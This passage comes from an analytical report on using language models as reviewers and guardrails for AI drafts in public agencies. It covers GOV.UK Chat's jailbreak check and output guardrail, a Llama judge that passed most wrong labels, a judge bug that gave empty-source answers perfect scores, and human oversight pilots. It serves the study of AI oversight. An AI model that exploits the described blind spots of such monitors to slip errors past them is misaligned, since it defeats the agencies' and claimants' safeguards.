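The sample must include enough drafts from each group that matters. If only 60 of the 300 drafts are refusals and none is wrong, the agency knows only that the error rate for refusals is below about 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, it needs 300 refusals. That is still small compared with the 13,043 claims that DWP staff re-examine for their annual estimates.

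Auditors miss errors too. If they notice only 70% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.4% instead of 1%. They would probably do better if they decided each case before seeing the draft or the model's verdict, since the Los Angeles caseworkers followed many wrong suggestions. Some errors cannot be detected from the file, so at least some audits should include a call to the claimant or the hospital.

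### Proposals for who should run the checks

These methods require an office with the staff and authority to use them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), in 1973 ACUS first urged US agencies to set up statistical quality assurance, drawing on the work of legal scholar Jerry Mashaw.

The 2021 recommendation from ACUS adds conditions that would suit a reviewing model well. Agencies should combine several methods of review and periodically assess whether the system achieves its goals. Quality reviewers should have enough time and face no pressure from the people whose work they examine. Those who look at a case before the decision is final should not interfere with the adjudicator's independence. This last condition could apply to a model's flag that an official feels obliged to obey.

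ACUS can only advise, and its statement that AI should support reviewers without displacing their judgment leaves much unspecified. If a model selects the cases that human reviewers see, they may judge every one well and still never see the errors the model misses. Reviewing a random sample as well would fix this, but the recommendation lists random sampling only as an available method and does not require it.

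*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) looks at whether German agencies could keep such checks going, based on interviews with six federal, state and municipal officials. Oversight mostly happened at fixed events, such as the start of a project or a new use of data. Separate data protection or security units gave their approval, after which agencies generally did not treat oversight as a continuing task. Only one official mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to the compliance units.

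The researchers argue that agents need continuous oversight because they act far more often than an approval unit can meet. They propose that the departments using the system do much of this oversight, with central coordination, and that technical staff and caseworkers have separate tools. A reviewing model presents a similar problem because the share of errors it catches can change whenever the law, the caseload or either model changes.

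But the same officials complained that staff outside digital units were already overworked and saw extra duties as a burden. Schmitz and colleagues also warn that the technology may influence the judgment of the workers who oversee it. Their evidence comes from only six people, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and they did not test the structure they propose.

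*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) recommends that a system save an "evidence bundle" for each important output, containing a record of the search, the documents considered and the documents excluded. A reviewer could then see whether certain kinds of evidence regularly go missing. In Keller's case, the bundle might show that the software found the specialist's letter but left it out of the summary. It would not help if the letter was in another claimant's file, because the search would not have covered that file.

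*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) offers the most detailed recent proposal, which covers AI in American agencies generally. An agency would keep a dossier on each important system, recording its purpose, error rates for different groups, monitoring plan and every change. The dossier would also state whether a person reviews all outputs, only flagged ones or none, and whether reviewers ever use their discretion. The agency would have to give public notice of any update that substantially changes outcomes. Replacing a model that checks outputs could require such notice, since it might change who is refused even if no rule had changed.

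Caputo proposes that internal audit units, outside government auditors and a central body for high-impact systems share the checking. If an agency met the audit standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit" and considers it more reliable than accepting an explanation that may not reflect how the system reached its output.

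Caputo concedes that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they audit, and that the scheme fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. Under this scheme, a claimant like Keller could challenge the system by identifying a specific flaw, but she would have to find it in technical documents, and she could not tell from an audit reporting a 1% error rate whether her own refusal was one of the errors.

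Caputo also wants random audits of the officials who sign off AI recommendations. An official who approves cases faster than anyone could read them, or who never overrides the system, is probably not reviewing anything. Speed is the better sign, because an official who reads every page may still find nothing to override. With the strong reviewer, about 1.1% of passed drafts are wrong, so about a third of batches of 100 contain no errors. An agency could check more reliably by adding a few drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many the official stops.

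## Government systems that already use a model as checker

Official records describe three British systems in which language models check one another's outputs or decide by vote. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the public, a tool at the transport department sorts replies to consultations, and one at the business department labels regulatory documents. The records explain in some detail how the systems work but give few figures for how many errors the checks catch.

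### The path of an answer through GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers only from guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, sets out most of the route from question to answer, and the developers have since published more detail. A question about free childcare, for example, goes through six steps:

1. Conventional software rejects the question if it contains anything that looks like a phone number, email address or card number.
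2. A language model checks whether the question is a jailbreak, meaning an attempt to trick the chatbot into an improper answer. A model also sorts questions by type, so that greetings and requests for advice get a different response.
3. Search software looks through about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 pages for those closest in meaning to the question, and favours current, relevant ones.
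4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the 2025 record, writes an answer based on those passages.
5. The output guardrail, which is another model call, checks the answer against a list of rules.
6. If the answer passes, the user sees it with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page for developers last updated in April 2026, gives the two short formats for the guardrail's verdict. "False | None" means that the answer broke no rule, and "True | 3, 4" means that it broke rules 3 and 4. Software then turns the numbers into names. The rules cover personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, among other things. The developers keep the full prompts private, partly because they contain inflammatory examples and would help an attacker.

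Keller's reviewing model produced a two-sentence explanation for its pass, but this model produces none. Developers can rerun the prompt in a testing tool and request an explanation, though it may not give the actual reasons for the result.

### One checking call instead of several

Testers tried to make the chatbot misbehave and got it to produce answers that better instructions seemed unlikely to prevent. The developers then added the guardrail. *Output guardrails* (2024) records the team's July decision and compares three designs.

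The first option was to make a separate model call for each rule. This would show which rule an answer had broken, and the team could use a different model for each rule. But every extra call adds cost and delay, and model providers limit how many calls a customer can make. With ten rules, 10,000 answers would need 100,000 checking calls.

Putting all the rules into one prompt reduces the number of calls to 10,000. The team expected this design to be less transparent and thought the checker might fail because the prompt was so complex. The third option, training a model specially for the task, seemed likely to be more accurate but would need a large set of examples and later retraining.

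The team chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. The team's tests had shown "good results for accuracy", though the record gives no figures. The format described in April 2026 lists the broken rules by number, which provides some of the transparency the team had expected to lose.

The 2024 decision did not settle whether the order of the rules affects the verdict or how often the guardrail would block a good answer. The team worried more about false alarms than about misses, which it considered acceptable in a closed pilot. That reasoning no longer applies because the chatbot is now open to the public.

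### Whether the checker is a different model

Claude Sonnet 4 probably checks its own answers in a separate call. In the 2025 record, the Government Digital Service writes that each answer passes through "another LLM", but Claude is the only model listed that generates text. The other listed model, Amazon's Titan, converts text into numbers for the search. The developers' page from April 2026 supports this reading, because it describes guardrails as "another call to the LLM".

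Neither document makes clear which model does the checking today. In March 2026 a product manager told a reader of the service's blog that the team uses smaller models wherever possible, so the guardrail might run on a smaller version of Claude.

Using the same model to write and check matters less here than it would in Keller's case. Models readily accept their own factual errors, but a model that has just misread the childcare rules can still recognise a stranger's phone number. Tone and advice are harder for the same model to check, because it may well approve a sentence that it considered suitable when writing.

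### Guardrail, judge model and human evaluators

GOV.UK Chat's developers also use judge models and people to evaluate answers, but these checks do not determine whether a user sees a particular answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) separates automated tests, manual evaluation and monitoring of the live service.

| Check | What it looks for | When | Can it block an answer? |
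|---|---|---|---|
| Output guardrail | Personal data, advice, political rhetoric, tone | Before the user sees the answer | Yes |
| LLM-as-a-judge | Accuracy, completeness, relevance, support in the sources | In tests of new versions | No |
| Human evaluation | Accuracy, completeness, quality of the conversation | On conversation logs and test answers | No |
| Live monitoring | Possible safety and quality problems | While the service is running | No, but it alerts staff |

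The transparency record also lists "quality" among the things the guardrail filters, but doesn't define it. Factual accuracy, however, is scored in the tests. If a chatbot built this way politely told Keller that only past months count towards the twelve, its guardrail might not stop the answer.

The judge models come from other suppliers, which gives the scores some protection against a model's tendency to rate its own work higher. *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the developers' guide to their testing software, mentions Amazon's Nova models as judges. A newer test uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

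The newer test measures faithfulness, meaning whether an answer agrees with its sources. The developer chaecramb (2025) explains in *Add faithfulness metric* that the judge model lists the facts in the sources, then the claims in the answer, and compares the two. For each claim it returns "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know). The score is the share of claims that did not get a "no".

An unsupported claim therefore counts as faithful unless the sources contradict it. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which the sources support six, contradict one and do not mention three. It scores 90%, but would score 60% if only supported claims counted. The choice of whether to count unsupported claims as faithful also greatly changed the judges' verdicts in the tests by Valjakka and colleagues.

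A bug in a test run showed how misleading the score can be. The chatbot answered a question about applying for a passport, and the judge found ten claims in the answer. The bug had left the judge without sources, and it returned "idk" for every claim. The answer still received a perfect score of 1.0, with the explanation that it "fully aligns with the retrieval context".

A code reviewer had asked about cases in which the judge found no facts in the sources. The developer made the program stop early in such cases, but it still gave them a perfect score. Another colleague found the bug after the team had adopted the code. The bug affected test runs in which the software had not saved the answer to its database, so it does not show that the live service gave wrong answers. An agency could catch this kind of failure by giving its judge an empty or unrelated source and checking that the score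 falls.

### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, with the public in two pilots. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website version, and 641 people later asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%.

Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the failures were incomplete rather than false. The accuracy figure combines experts' ratings with automated scores, so any bias in the automated tools would affect it. The Government Digital Service credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better models, so the figures don't show what the guardrail contributed.

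The guardrails also stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts counted during the pilots. The count may omit attempts that nobody recognised, and according to the transparency record, no test can guarantee that every future attempt will fail.

The Government Digital Service's accounts do not give the output guardrail's catch rate, its false alarm rate or the share of answers it blocks. The published results set only a loose upper limit on false alarms. The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the blocked answers are among the other 12%, the guardrail wrongly blocks answers to at most 12% of these questions, and probably far fewer, since the chatbot also fails to answer for other reasons. The service keeps questions, answers and details of each model response for 12 months, so it has the records needed to estimate the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

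### Checking an answer before showing it

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in the pilots, and users were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster ones. One remedy is streaming, which users liked in tests. It displays the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest.

Streaming conflicts with a guardrail that checks the finished answer, because the user starts reading before the check takes place. If the guardrail then finds a stranger's address, the chatbot could withdraw the answer, but the user may have already seen the address. Checking each sentence before displaying it would work for an email address, but could miss advice spread across several individually harmless sentences. It would also require several checking calls per answer, an expense the team avoided in 2024. The Government Digital Service says streaming would require it to redesign some of its guardrails,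 and in March 2026 it was still considering whether to do so.

The chatbot went live in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the recent pilot. If all 15,000 questions had been within scope, and the chatbot had answered 88% of them with 90% accuracy, about 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate or incomplete.

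Use of the chatbot could grow quickly. The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users in May, and they can choose whether to turn the chatbot on (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). The Government Digital Service also planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot on the website later in the year.

### Majority votes on consultation replies

Britain's Department for Transport runs about 55 public consultations a year, and some attract hundreds of thousands of replies. The department and the Alan Turing Institute built a tool that finds the main themes in the replies and then marks which themes each reply mentions. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes both steps.

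The tool first uses several model calls to read the replies in different random orders and propose themes, then more calls to merge the duplicates. People read a sample of replies and correct the list. Several models then label every reply separately, and the tool assigns a theme only if a majority of them choose it. With three models, a complaint that the last bus leaves too early would count under "evening services" if at least two chose that theme.

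None of these models reviews another's draft, so the vote works like the panels described earlier. All the voters come from Google's Gemini family, which makes shared errors more likely than in a panel drawn from several families. The evaluation does not give the number of voters or their versions, so they may be repeated calls to a single model. The Department for Transport reports that voting improved the results but gives no figures.

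The department measured accuracy with F₁, which combines the share of the tool's themes that people also assigned with the share of people's themes that the tool found. If people assign two themes to a reply and the tool assigns those two plus a third, F₁ is 0.8. The average was 0.75 on 11 questions that people had labelled without seeing the tool's work. The tool found 90% of the themes people had assigned, but only 71% of the themes it assigned matched theirs, so it assigned too many even with the vote.

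In live consultations, researchers started from the tool's labels and changed those they disagreed with. F₁ was then 0.93 on 720 replies to seven other questions. Easier questions or newer models may explain some of the difference. The department also acknowledges that people tend to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen, which would raise the score too.

The tool generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but on eight of the ten questions compared, those people were crowdworkers. On a question that two experienced researchers labelled independently, the researchers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, compared with 0.60 between the tool and people.

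After approving the themes, staff can choose whether to review the labels formally, so the vote may be the only systematic check on the labels. The team had hoped to use the model's confidence to find doubtful labels, but its confidence appeared close to the maximum for every label tested, including those that people considered wrong. The team suggests using disagreement between the votes instead, which would miss any mistake that all the votes share.

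### Accuracy for different groups of people

The researchers also tested whether the tool was less accurate for some groups, for instance because it misread slang or imperfect English. About 1,200 people recruited online answered three questions each, and the researchers compared F₁ between groups, holding other characteristics constant. The average F₁ on these questions was 0.72 to 0.73.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in F₁ | Statistically significant |
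|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | White | +0.03 | Yes |
| Mixed or multiple ethnic groups | White | +0.03 | Yes |
| Black or Black British | White | +0.02 | No |
| English not main language | English main language | −0.01 | No |
| Disabled | Not disabled | +0.01 | No |
| Aged 60 and over | Under 30 | +0.02 | No |
| Men | Women | −0.01 | No |

Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* states that the tool was systematically less accurate for some groups, but the evaluation found no evidence of this. The two significant differences are small and favour minority groups.

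The test was limited, though. Only 129 participants had a main language other than English, and given the uncertainty, the true shortfall could be about 0.05. People who join an online research panel also probably write better English than some people who reply to consultations. The sample included only 11 people aged 70 or over and seven with no formal qualifications, too few to analyse. The researchers also did not test whether the tool overlooks themes that matter mainly to one group. The vote on labels could not correct such omissions.

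### A judge that passed almost everything

The published results for the third system are detailed enough to put an upper limit on the catch rate. The Department for Business and Trade's *Regulatory Language Processor* (2026) describes a tool that labels regulatory documents with details such as their audience and the date they take effect. The work began in 2024 with Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from Meta. The team knew a different model would make a better judge, but getting permission to use one was difficult, so Llama checked its own labels.

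A professional archivist marked the labels too. Of Llama's audience labels, the archivist accepted 45% and Llama accepted 95%. So out of every 100 labels, 55 were wrong and Llama flagged five. Even if all five flags were right, it caught only 9% of the errors. The same calculation for other types of label, assuming that both sets of percentages cover the same documents, gives these limits:

| Label | Wrong, according to the archivist | Flagged by Llama | Highest possible catch rate |
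|---|---|---|---|
| Document type | 65% | 1% | 2% |
| Audience | 55% | 5% | 9% |
| Country covered | 15% | 2% | 13% |
| Date valid | 26% | 4% | 15% |
| Regulatory topics | 18% | 11% | 61% |

Some of these errors are debatable. For a document on oil storage, the archivist rejected "businesses" as the audience and accepted "companies storing oil". The document type labels were poor partly because the instructions did not list the permitted types. After the team added the list, a sample check found 70% correct, up from 35%.

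The department partly blames the low number of flags on Llama "marking its own homework". That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama was just as lenient with people's labels. One of the two human labellers had no background in regulation, and the archivist accepted only 20% of that person's dates, while Llama accepted all of them. On regulatory topics, Llama was stricter with its own labels than with either person's. A different judge might therefore do little better if it were equally small and equally weak on regulation, but a current, larger model might do much better.

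The Department for Business and Trade concluded that its judge model could not replace random sampling. It plans to have people check about 400 documents out of 30,000. It hopes to sample less once the judge improves, but smaller samples would make it less likely to notice if the judge got worse again.

### When the check is not documented

All three systems are British, and Britain has a transparency standard under which public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools. These three systems are weak evidence of how common reviewing models are in countries such as Canada, Australia or Singapore.

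Without such records, outsiders can only guess how a system checks its answers. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. At first it contradicted some of President Donald Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it soon stopped answering certain political questions, though it still rejected other claims. The change could have come from new instructions to the model, a filter on questions or an output guardrail against political rhetoric, and a user could not tell which.

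## Benefits, tax and immigration pilots in which people do the checking

When agencies have tried AI on asylum, unemployment and disability cases, people have usually done the final check. A reviewing model would replace or support this work, so these trials give some idea of how long checking takes and how many faults it finds. They also show how officials treat text prepared by software.

### Asylum summaries that specialists read first

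Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has a tool that uses a language model to summarise transcripts of applicants' interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. The tool was used by 60 decision-makers in the first pilot and 45 in the second, and each pilot had a comparison group of 15 who worked without it.

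Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way.

The specialists rejected 9% of the summaries, and decision-makers never received those. The faulty summaries that did reach decision-makers were ones the specialists had missed, and there is no figure for these. If, for example, the specialists caught 80% of the faulty summaries and rejected no good ones, about 2.5% of the summaries that reached decision-makers were faulty. Without the specialists, it would have been 11.25%.

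Decision-makers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The participants logged these times themselves, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The comparison leaves out the specialists' time. Checking a summary for omissions requires knowing the transcript, so if a specialist needed more than 23 minutes per summary, the pilot used more staff time than it saved.

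A reviewing model could do this job cheaply, and the specialists' verdicts would make a good but small test of it. If the 334 logged cases were all the summaries that passed, the specialists rejected about 33. A model that flagged 26 of those 33 could have a true catch rate from about 62% to 89%. A test this size could rule out a useless reviewer but not show which of two decent ones is better.

The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered that survey, so this is about six people. Only 42% of respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Some users said in interviews that they saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple. References would make it easier for a person or a model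 to check what a summary contains, though they would not show what it omits.

The Home Office checked whether decisions got worse by putting a sample from both groups through its normal quality assessment. Similar proportions passed, and assessors blamed none of the failures on the tool. The published note gives neither the proportions nor the size of the sample, so a small effect on quality could easily have gone unnoticed. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the groups, but the pilot was too small to test this for every kind of applicant.

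### What checking remains now that the tool is live

The summary tool went into use on 27 April 2026. Earlier that month, a member of Parliament had asked for the error rates of AI tools in asylum casework. In the written answer *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris (2026) gave the 9% and 23% figures from the pilots and no newer ones.

Another question that month was about what the Home Office does to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Staff also regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions, including whether the caseworker considered every document submitted. Arrangements for evaluating the summary tool and collecting feedback were still "being set out".

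The answer does not mention a specialist who reads each summary before the caseworker does. If none does, the caseworker is the main check, and the share of summaries reaching caseworkers with faults could be close to what the specialists found before they removed any. The tool may have improved since 2024, but showing this would require repeating the specialists' exercise on a few hundred live summaries.

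The duty to read everything is also in some tension with the time saved. Users described the summary as a refresher, so part of the saving may come from not rereading the transcript before writing the decision, which would be fairly safe. If part of it comes from reading the transcript faster the first time, the caseworker is less likely to notice something missing from the summary. The 23-minute figure does not show how much of the saving comes from each.

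The Home Office designed its other asylum tool, which searches country policy documents, so that users have to open the full document before relying on it. Decision-makers still saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Experts continue to test the tool, and staff can report errors to a dedicated inbox.

### A trial that compared the tool with unaided staff

Colorado's labour department tested an AI tool under stricter conditions. Its adjudicators decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for unemployment insurance. When the worker and the employer give conflicting accounts, or leave something out, the adjudicator sends them further questions. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which suggests topics for these questions and then drafts them for the adjudicator to edit. It runs on small Llama models,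 trained on the state's past claims, because the agencies required the claims data to stay inside the department's secure system.

Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each adjudicator spent one week with the tool and one week without it, in random order, so the comparison did not depend on whether the better adjudicators got the tool. Four adjudicators received each claim, two with the tool and two without. The trial produced 788 drafts.

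Six members of the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers asked which draft would be better to send to a real recipient, but did not define a good draft. The reviewers answered on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one draft to a strong preference for the other. Some pairs included the questions the department had originally sent, or unedited drafts by the model.

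| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool against adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference | 0.37 |
| Adjudicator with tool against model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with tool preferred | Below 0.001 |
| Adjudicator alone against original questions | 105 | 56% preferred the adjudicator, 26% the original | 0.001 |
| Model alone against original questions | 90 | 54% preferred the model, 31% the original | 0.1 |

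The last column is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the reviewers had no real preference. Magesh and colleagues describe the model as significantly better than the original questions, but the probability for that comparison is 0.1, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

Adjudicators working alone beat the department's old files by a slightly wider margin than the model did. Without that comparison, the model's result would have looked like a good reason to buy the tool. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, since the department chose them rather than picking at random. They also had no backlog to clear, and people often take more care when they know they are being studied. The model did not measurably improve the adjudicators' drafts, although they improved the drafts it wrote.

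The tool didn't save the adjudicators time either. The average difference was four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance. The tool sped up some of the easiest claims, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent the time they had gained on editing. All eight still called it useful, and half believed it saved time. An agency that judged a reviewing model by a staff survey could be misled in the same way.

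The tool may have helped weaker adjudicators. Two of them said it often suggested topics they might have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, and using it closed the gap. This would matter to claimants, whose result should not depend on who handles the file. But the evidence comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by the pair's survey answers, so another trial would have to confirm it.

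The reviewers judged the questions rather than the decisions, and the trial did not track whether better questions led to more correct awards. A trial of a reviewing model could use most of the same design, with some officials seeing the model's verdict and others working on the same drafts without it. If the agency instead gave every official the model's verdicts and errors fell, it could not tell whether the model had caught them or people had been more careful that year.

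### Five minutes to check a ruling

Nevada uses AI at a later and more consequential stage, in unemployment appeals. After the pandemic the state had a backlog of more than 40,000 of them. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, officials now hold the hearings by video and feed the transcript to a system developed with Google. The system compares the transcript with relevant cases and state and federal law, then recommends a decision. The referee who heard the appeal checks the recommendation and the law it cites, then issues the ruling.

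Carl Stanfield, the chief information officer of the department that runs the appeals, said the draft takes two minutes and the referee's check takes another three to five. The work used to take hours. Hearings last up to five hours, and at ordinary speaking and reading speeds, the transcript of a five-hour hearing would take about three hours to read, so a referee who spends five minutes is checking the draft mostly from memory.

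Stanfield argues that referees attended the hearing and know what to look for. This is a fair point about the facts, since a referee would probably notice if the draft gave the wrong reason for a dismissal. The argument works less well for the law, because Stanfield also credits the system with finding provisions that the referee may never have seen, which the referee then verifies. A referee can quickly confirm that a provision exists, but confirming that it is the right one requires knowing which others might apply, and that is the research the system was supposed to save. The fifty-state test by Afane and colleagues showed that unemployment law is hard for such tools to search, though Nevada's system may do better than the ones they tested.

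Route Fifty reports that the backlog was nearly gone by 2025, which is evidence of speed. It gives no error rate and no figure for how often referees change a recommendation. The state could learn more by having other referees decide a sample of appeals from the recordings, without seeing the draft. A reviewing model could also help if it searched the law before reading the draft, because the referee could then compare two sets of provisions.

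### Software that checks what people write

At the US Social Security Administration, software called Insight looks for mistakes in disability decisions written by people. It is older than today's language models. Glaze and colleagues explain that when a member of staff runs Insight on a decision, it extracts the findings and reasons from the text and fetches facts about the claimant from the agency's case system. It then uses fixed rules and machine learning to look for about 30 kinds of problem. For example, it can compare the claimant's date of birth with an age-related regulation that the decision cites.

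The date of birth comes from a database, not the draft, so an error in the text does not affect this check. Hearings staff run Insight on drafts before the agency issues them, and appeals staff run it on decisions already issued. Insight proposes no remedy, and users see an on-screen reminder to treat its alerts as a starting point for their own analysis.

Insight depended on years of preparation. The appeals office had mapped the rules into a decision tree with about 2,000 types of decision. It had also agreed that a good decision was factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and consistent with policy. Analysts recorded why they sent decisions back, which later helped the developers choose which problems to flag. The analysts found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent, and that many probably came from shortcuts that usually worked. Software is well suited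 to such errors, because an official who skipped a step out of habit has little reason to resist a reminder.

Keller's refusal would be harder for Insight to check, because Insight reads the decision and structured data about the case. If the specialist's letter appears only as a scanned page in her file, a refusal that never mentions the letter could look complete. Glaze and colleagues say that such tools need the same information as their human counterparts to match them.

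The agency tried Insight with volunteers in early 2017 and found that it did not slow them down. Most of those who answered a survey thought its feedback was accurate. Later internal studies associated its use with better drafts and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues describe the formal evaluation of its effect on accuracy as limited. Staff who choose to use Insight may already be more careful, so the association with better drafts does not prove that Insight improved them.

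### Tests without records at the tax agency

A more basic problem is that people may check an AI system without recording how they did it, as an audit of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) illustrates. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, issued *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that IRS staff told the auditors they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI systems. Of five cases, one had documents that set out the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents.

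Even if the undocumented checks were good, nobody can repeat them when the data change or see whether two teams applied the same standard. Managers accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but the auditors found that managers had not made record-keeping a priority. The IRS agreed with the auditors' recommendations and committed to completing impact assessments for the high-impact AI systems already in use as of November 2026.

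Five cases are too few to describe the whole IRS, which had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, compared with 10 reported in August 2022. Those figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The uses include choosing tax returns to audit and answering taxpayers' questions. GAO also found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools. Meanwhile, the IRS's governance policy calls for independent reviews of every high-impact use.

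An agency in that position might well see a reviewing model as a way to get by with fewer people. Such a model can also log each verdict automatically, while many human checks leave less of a record. But the agency would have one more AI system to test and document.

### How far officials follow the software

Magesh and colleagues found little evidence that adjudicators in Colorado tended to trust the model's drafts too much (automation bias) or to dismiss them (algorithmic aversion). The researchers compared each draft with the version the adjudicator finally submitted. Adjudicators sent the draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. In most of the remaining cases they edited it, and the quality reviewers preferred the edited versions.

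This is partly reassuring, but the adjudicators had no backlog and knew they were in a trial. More importantly, the researchers had not planted any errors to test whether adjudicators would catch them. An adjudicator can reword three questions without noticing that a fourth is missing, and the similarity measure would count that as active editing. An unchanged draft also doesn't prove that nobody read it, since some drafts need no changes.

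The Home Office relied on interviews, in which none of the 11 people asked about the summary tool felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people can be influenced without noticing, and officials have an obvious reason not to admit relying on a machine.

The Los Angeles experiment by Gosciak and colleagues is better evidence of how caseworkers respond to bad advice, because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers followed many of the wrong ones. The caseworkers were answering a quiz, so officials who sign real decisions may be more careful, though they may also be more tired. The result doesn't contradict the Colorado one, since people can edit a draft actively and still accept a mistake in it.

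Officials may also follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. An official who suspected people with back injuries of exaggerating might fail to question the reviewer's pass on Keller's refusal, but dispute a flag. An agency could not detect this from overall figures for how often officials follow the reviewer. It would have to compare how they respond to similar flags for different groups of claimants, and look at awards and refusals separately.

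In another project, the Social Security Administration built a model to estimate which pending claims were likely to succeed, and moved those claims up the queue. It did not show the estimates to the people deciding the claims, so as not to influence them unduly. The model marked far too many cases as likely awards: 10%, when only about 2.5% to 3% normally succeeded in full. Because the estimates affected only the order of the work, the main harm from a wrong one was that some other claimant waited longer.

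### Whether a second model's approval makes people less careful

None of these pilots and experiments measured what happens when an official knows that a second model has already approved a draft. The asylum pilots came closest, because decision-makers received only summaries that specialists had approved. But no group received unchecked summaries, so the pilots cannot show whether the specialists' approval changed how decision-makers read the summaries.

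A second model could make officials' checks more or less careful. Officials who trust it could read the drafts it passes quickly and spend the time they save on the ones it flags. A flag that names a missing document also gives them something specific to look for. Officials would then check flagged drafts more carefully and passed drafts less carefully, which helps only if the model's passes are reliable. A Nevada referee who already spends only three to five minutes on a ruling has little room to cut back on checking.

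Showing officials only the flags would not help much. Once they know that a model reads every draft, they will take the absence of a flag as approval. An agency could instead ask them to record their own view before seeing the model's verdict. That protects their independence but loses most of the time the model was meant to save, so it may suit a sample of cases better than all of them.

A direct test would include drafts with known errors that the reviewing model had passed. Officials would see the pass on some drafts and no verdict on others, and researchers would compare how many errors the officials caught in each condition. Suppose officials catch 60% of the errors without the pass and 40% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, officials would need to read about 97 faulty drafts in each condition, and more if they varied a lot in skill. If one draft in ten were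 faulty, the trial would need about 1,940 readings in total, roughly two and a half times the number of drafts the Colorado trial produced. Planting errors in a larger share of the drafts would make the trial smaller, but officials would soon notice how common the errors were and read more suspiciously than they do at work.

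## Failures of automated decision systems, and what a second model could have caught

Benefit systems in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain have wrongly accused or cut off large numbers of people, and inquiries, audits and lawsuits have since established much of what went wrong. None of these systems relied on a language model or had one reviewing its outputs, so any account of what a reviewing model could have caught is counterfactual. It depends on which documents the model would have received and whether anyone would have acted on its flags. Two American court orders from 2025, which did contain text from language models, make a useful comparison.

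### Robodebt and income averaging

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, an automated system known as Robodebt compared these reports with tax records to find overpayments. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the method, called income averaging. The system took a person's earnings over a longer period from tax office records and divided them equally among the fortnights in that period. If the result was higher than the person had reported, and the person could not explain the difference, the system issued a demand for repayment.

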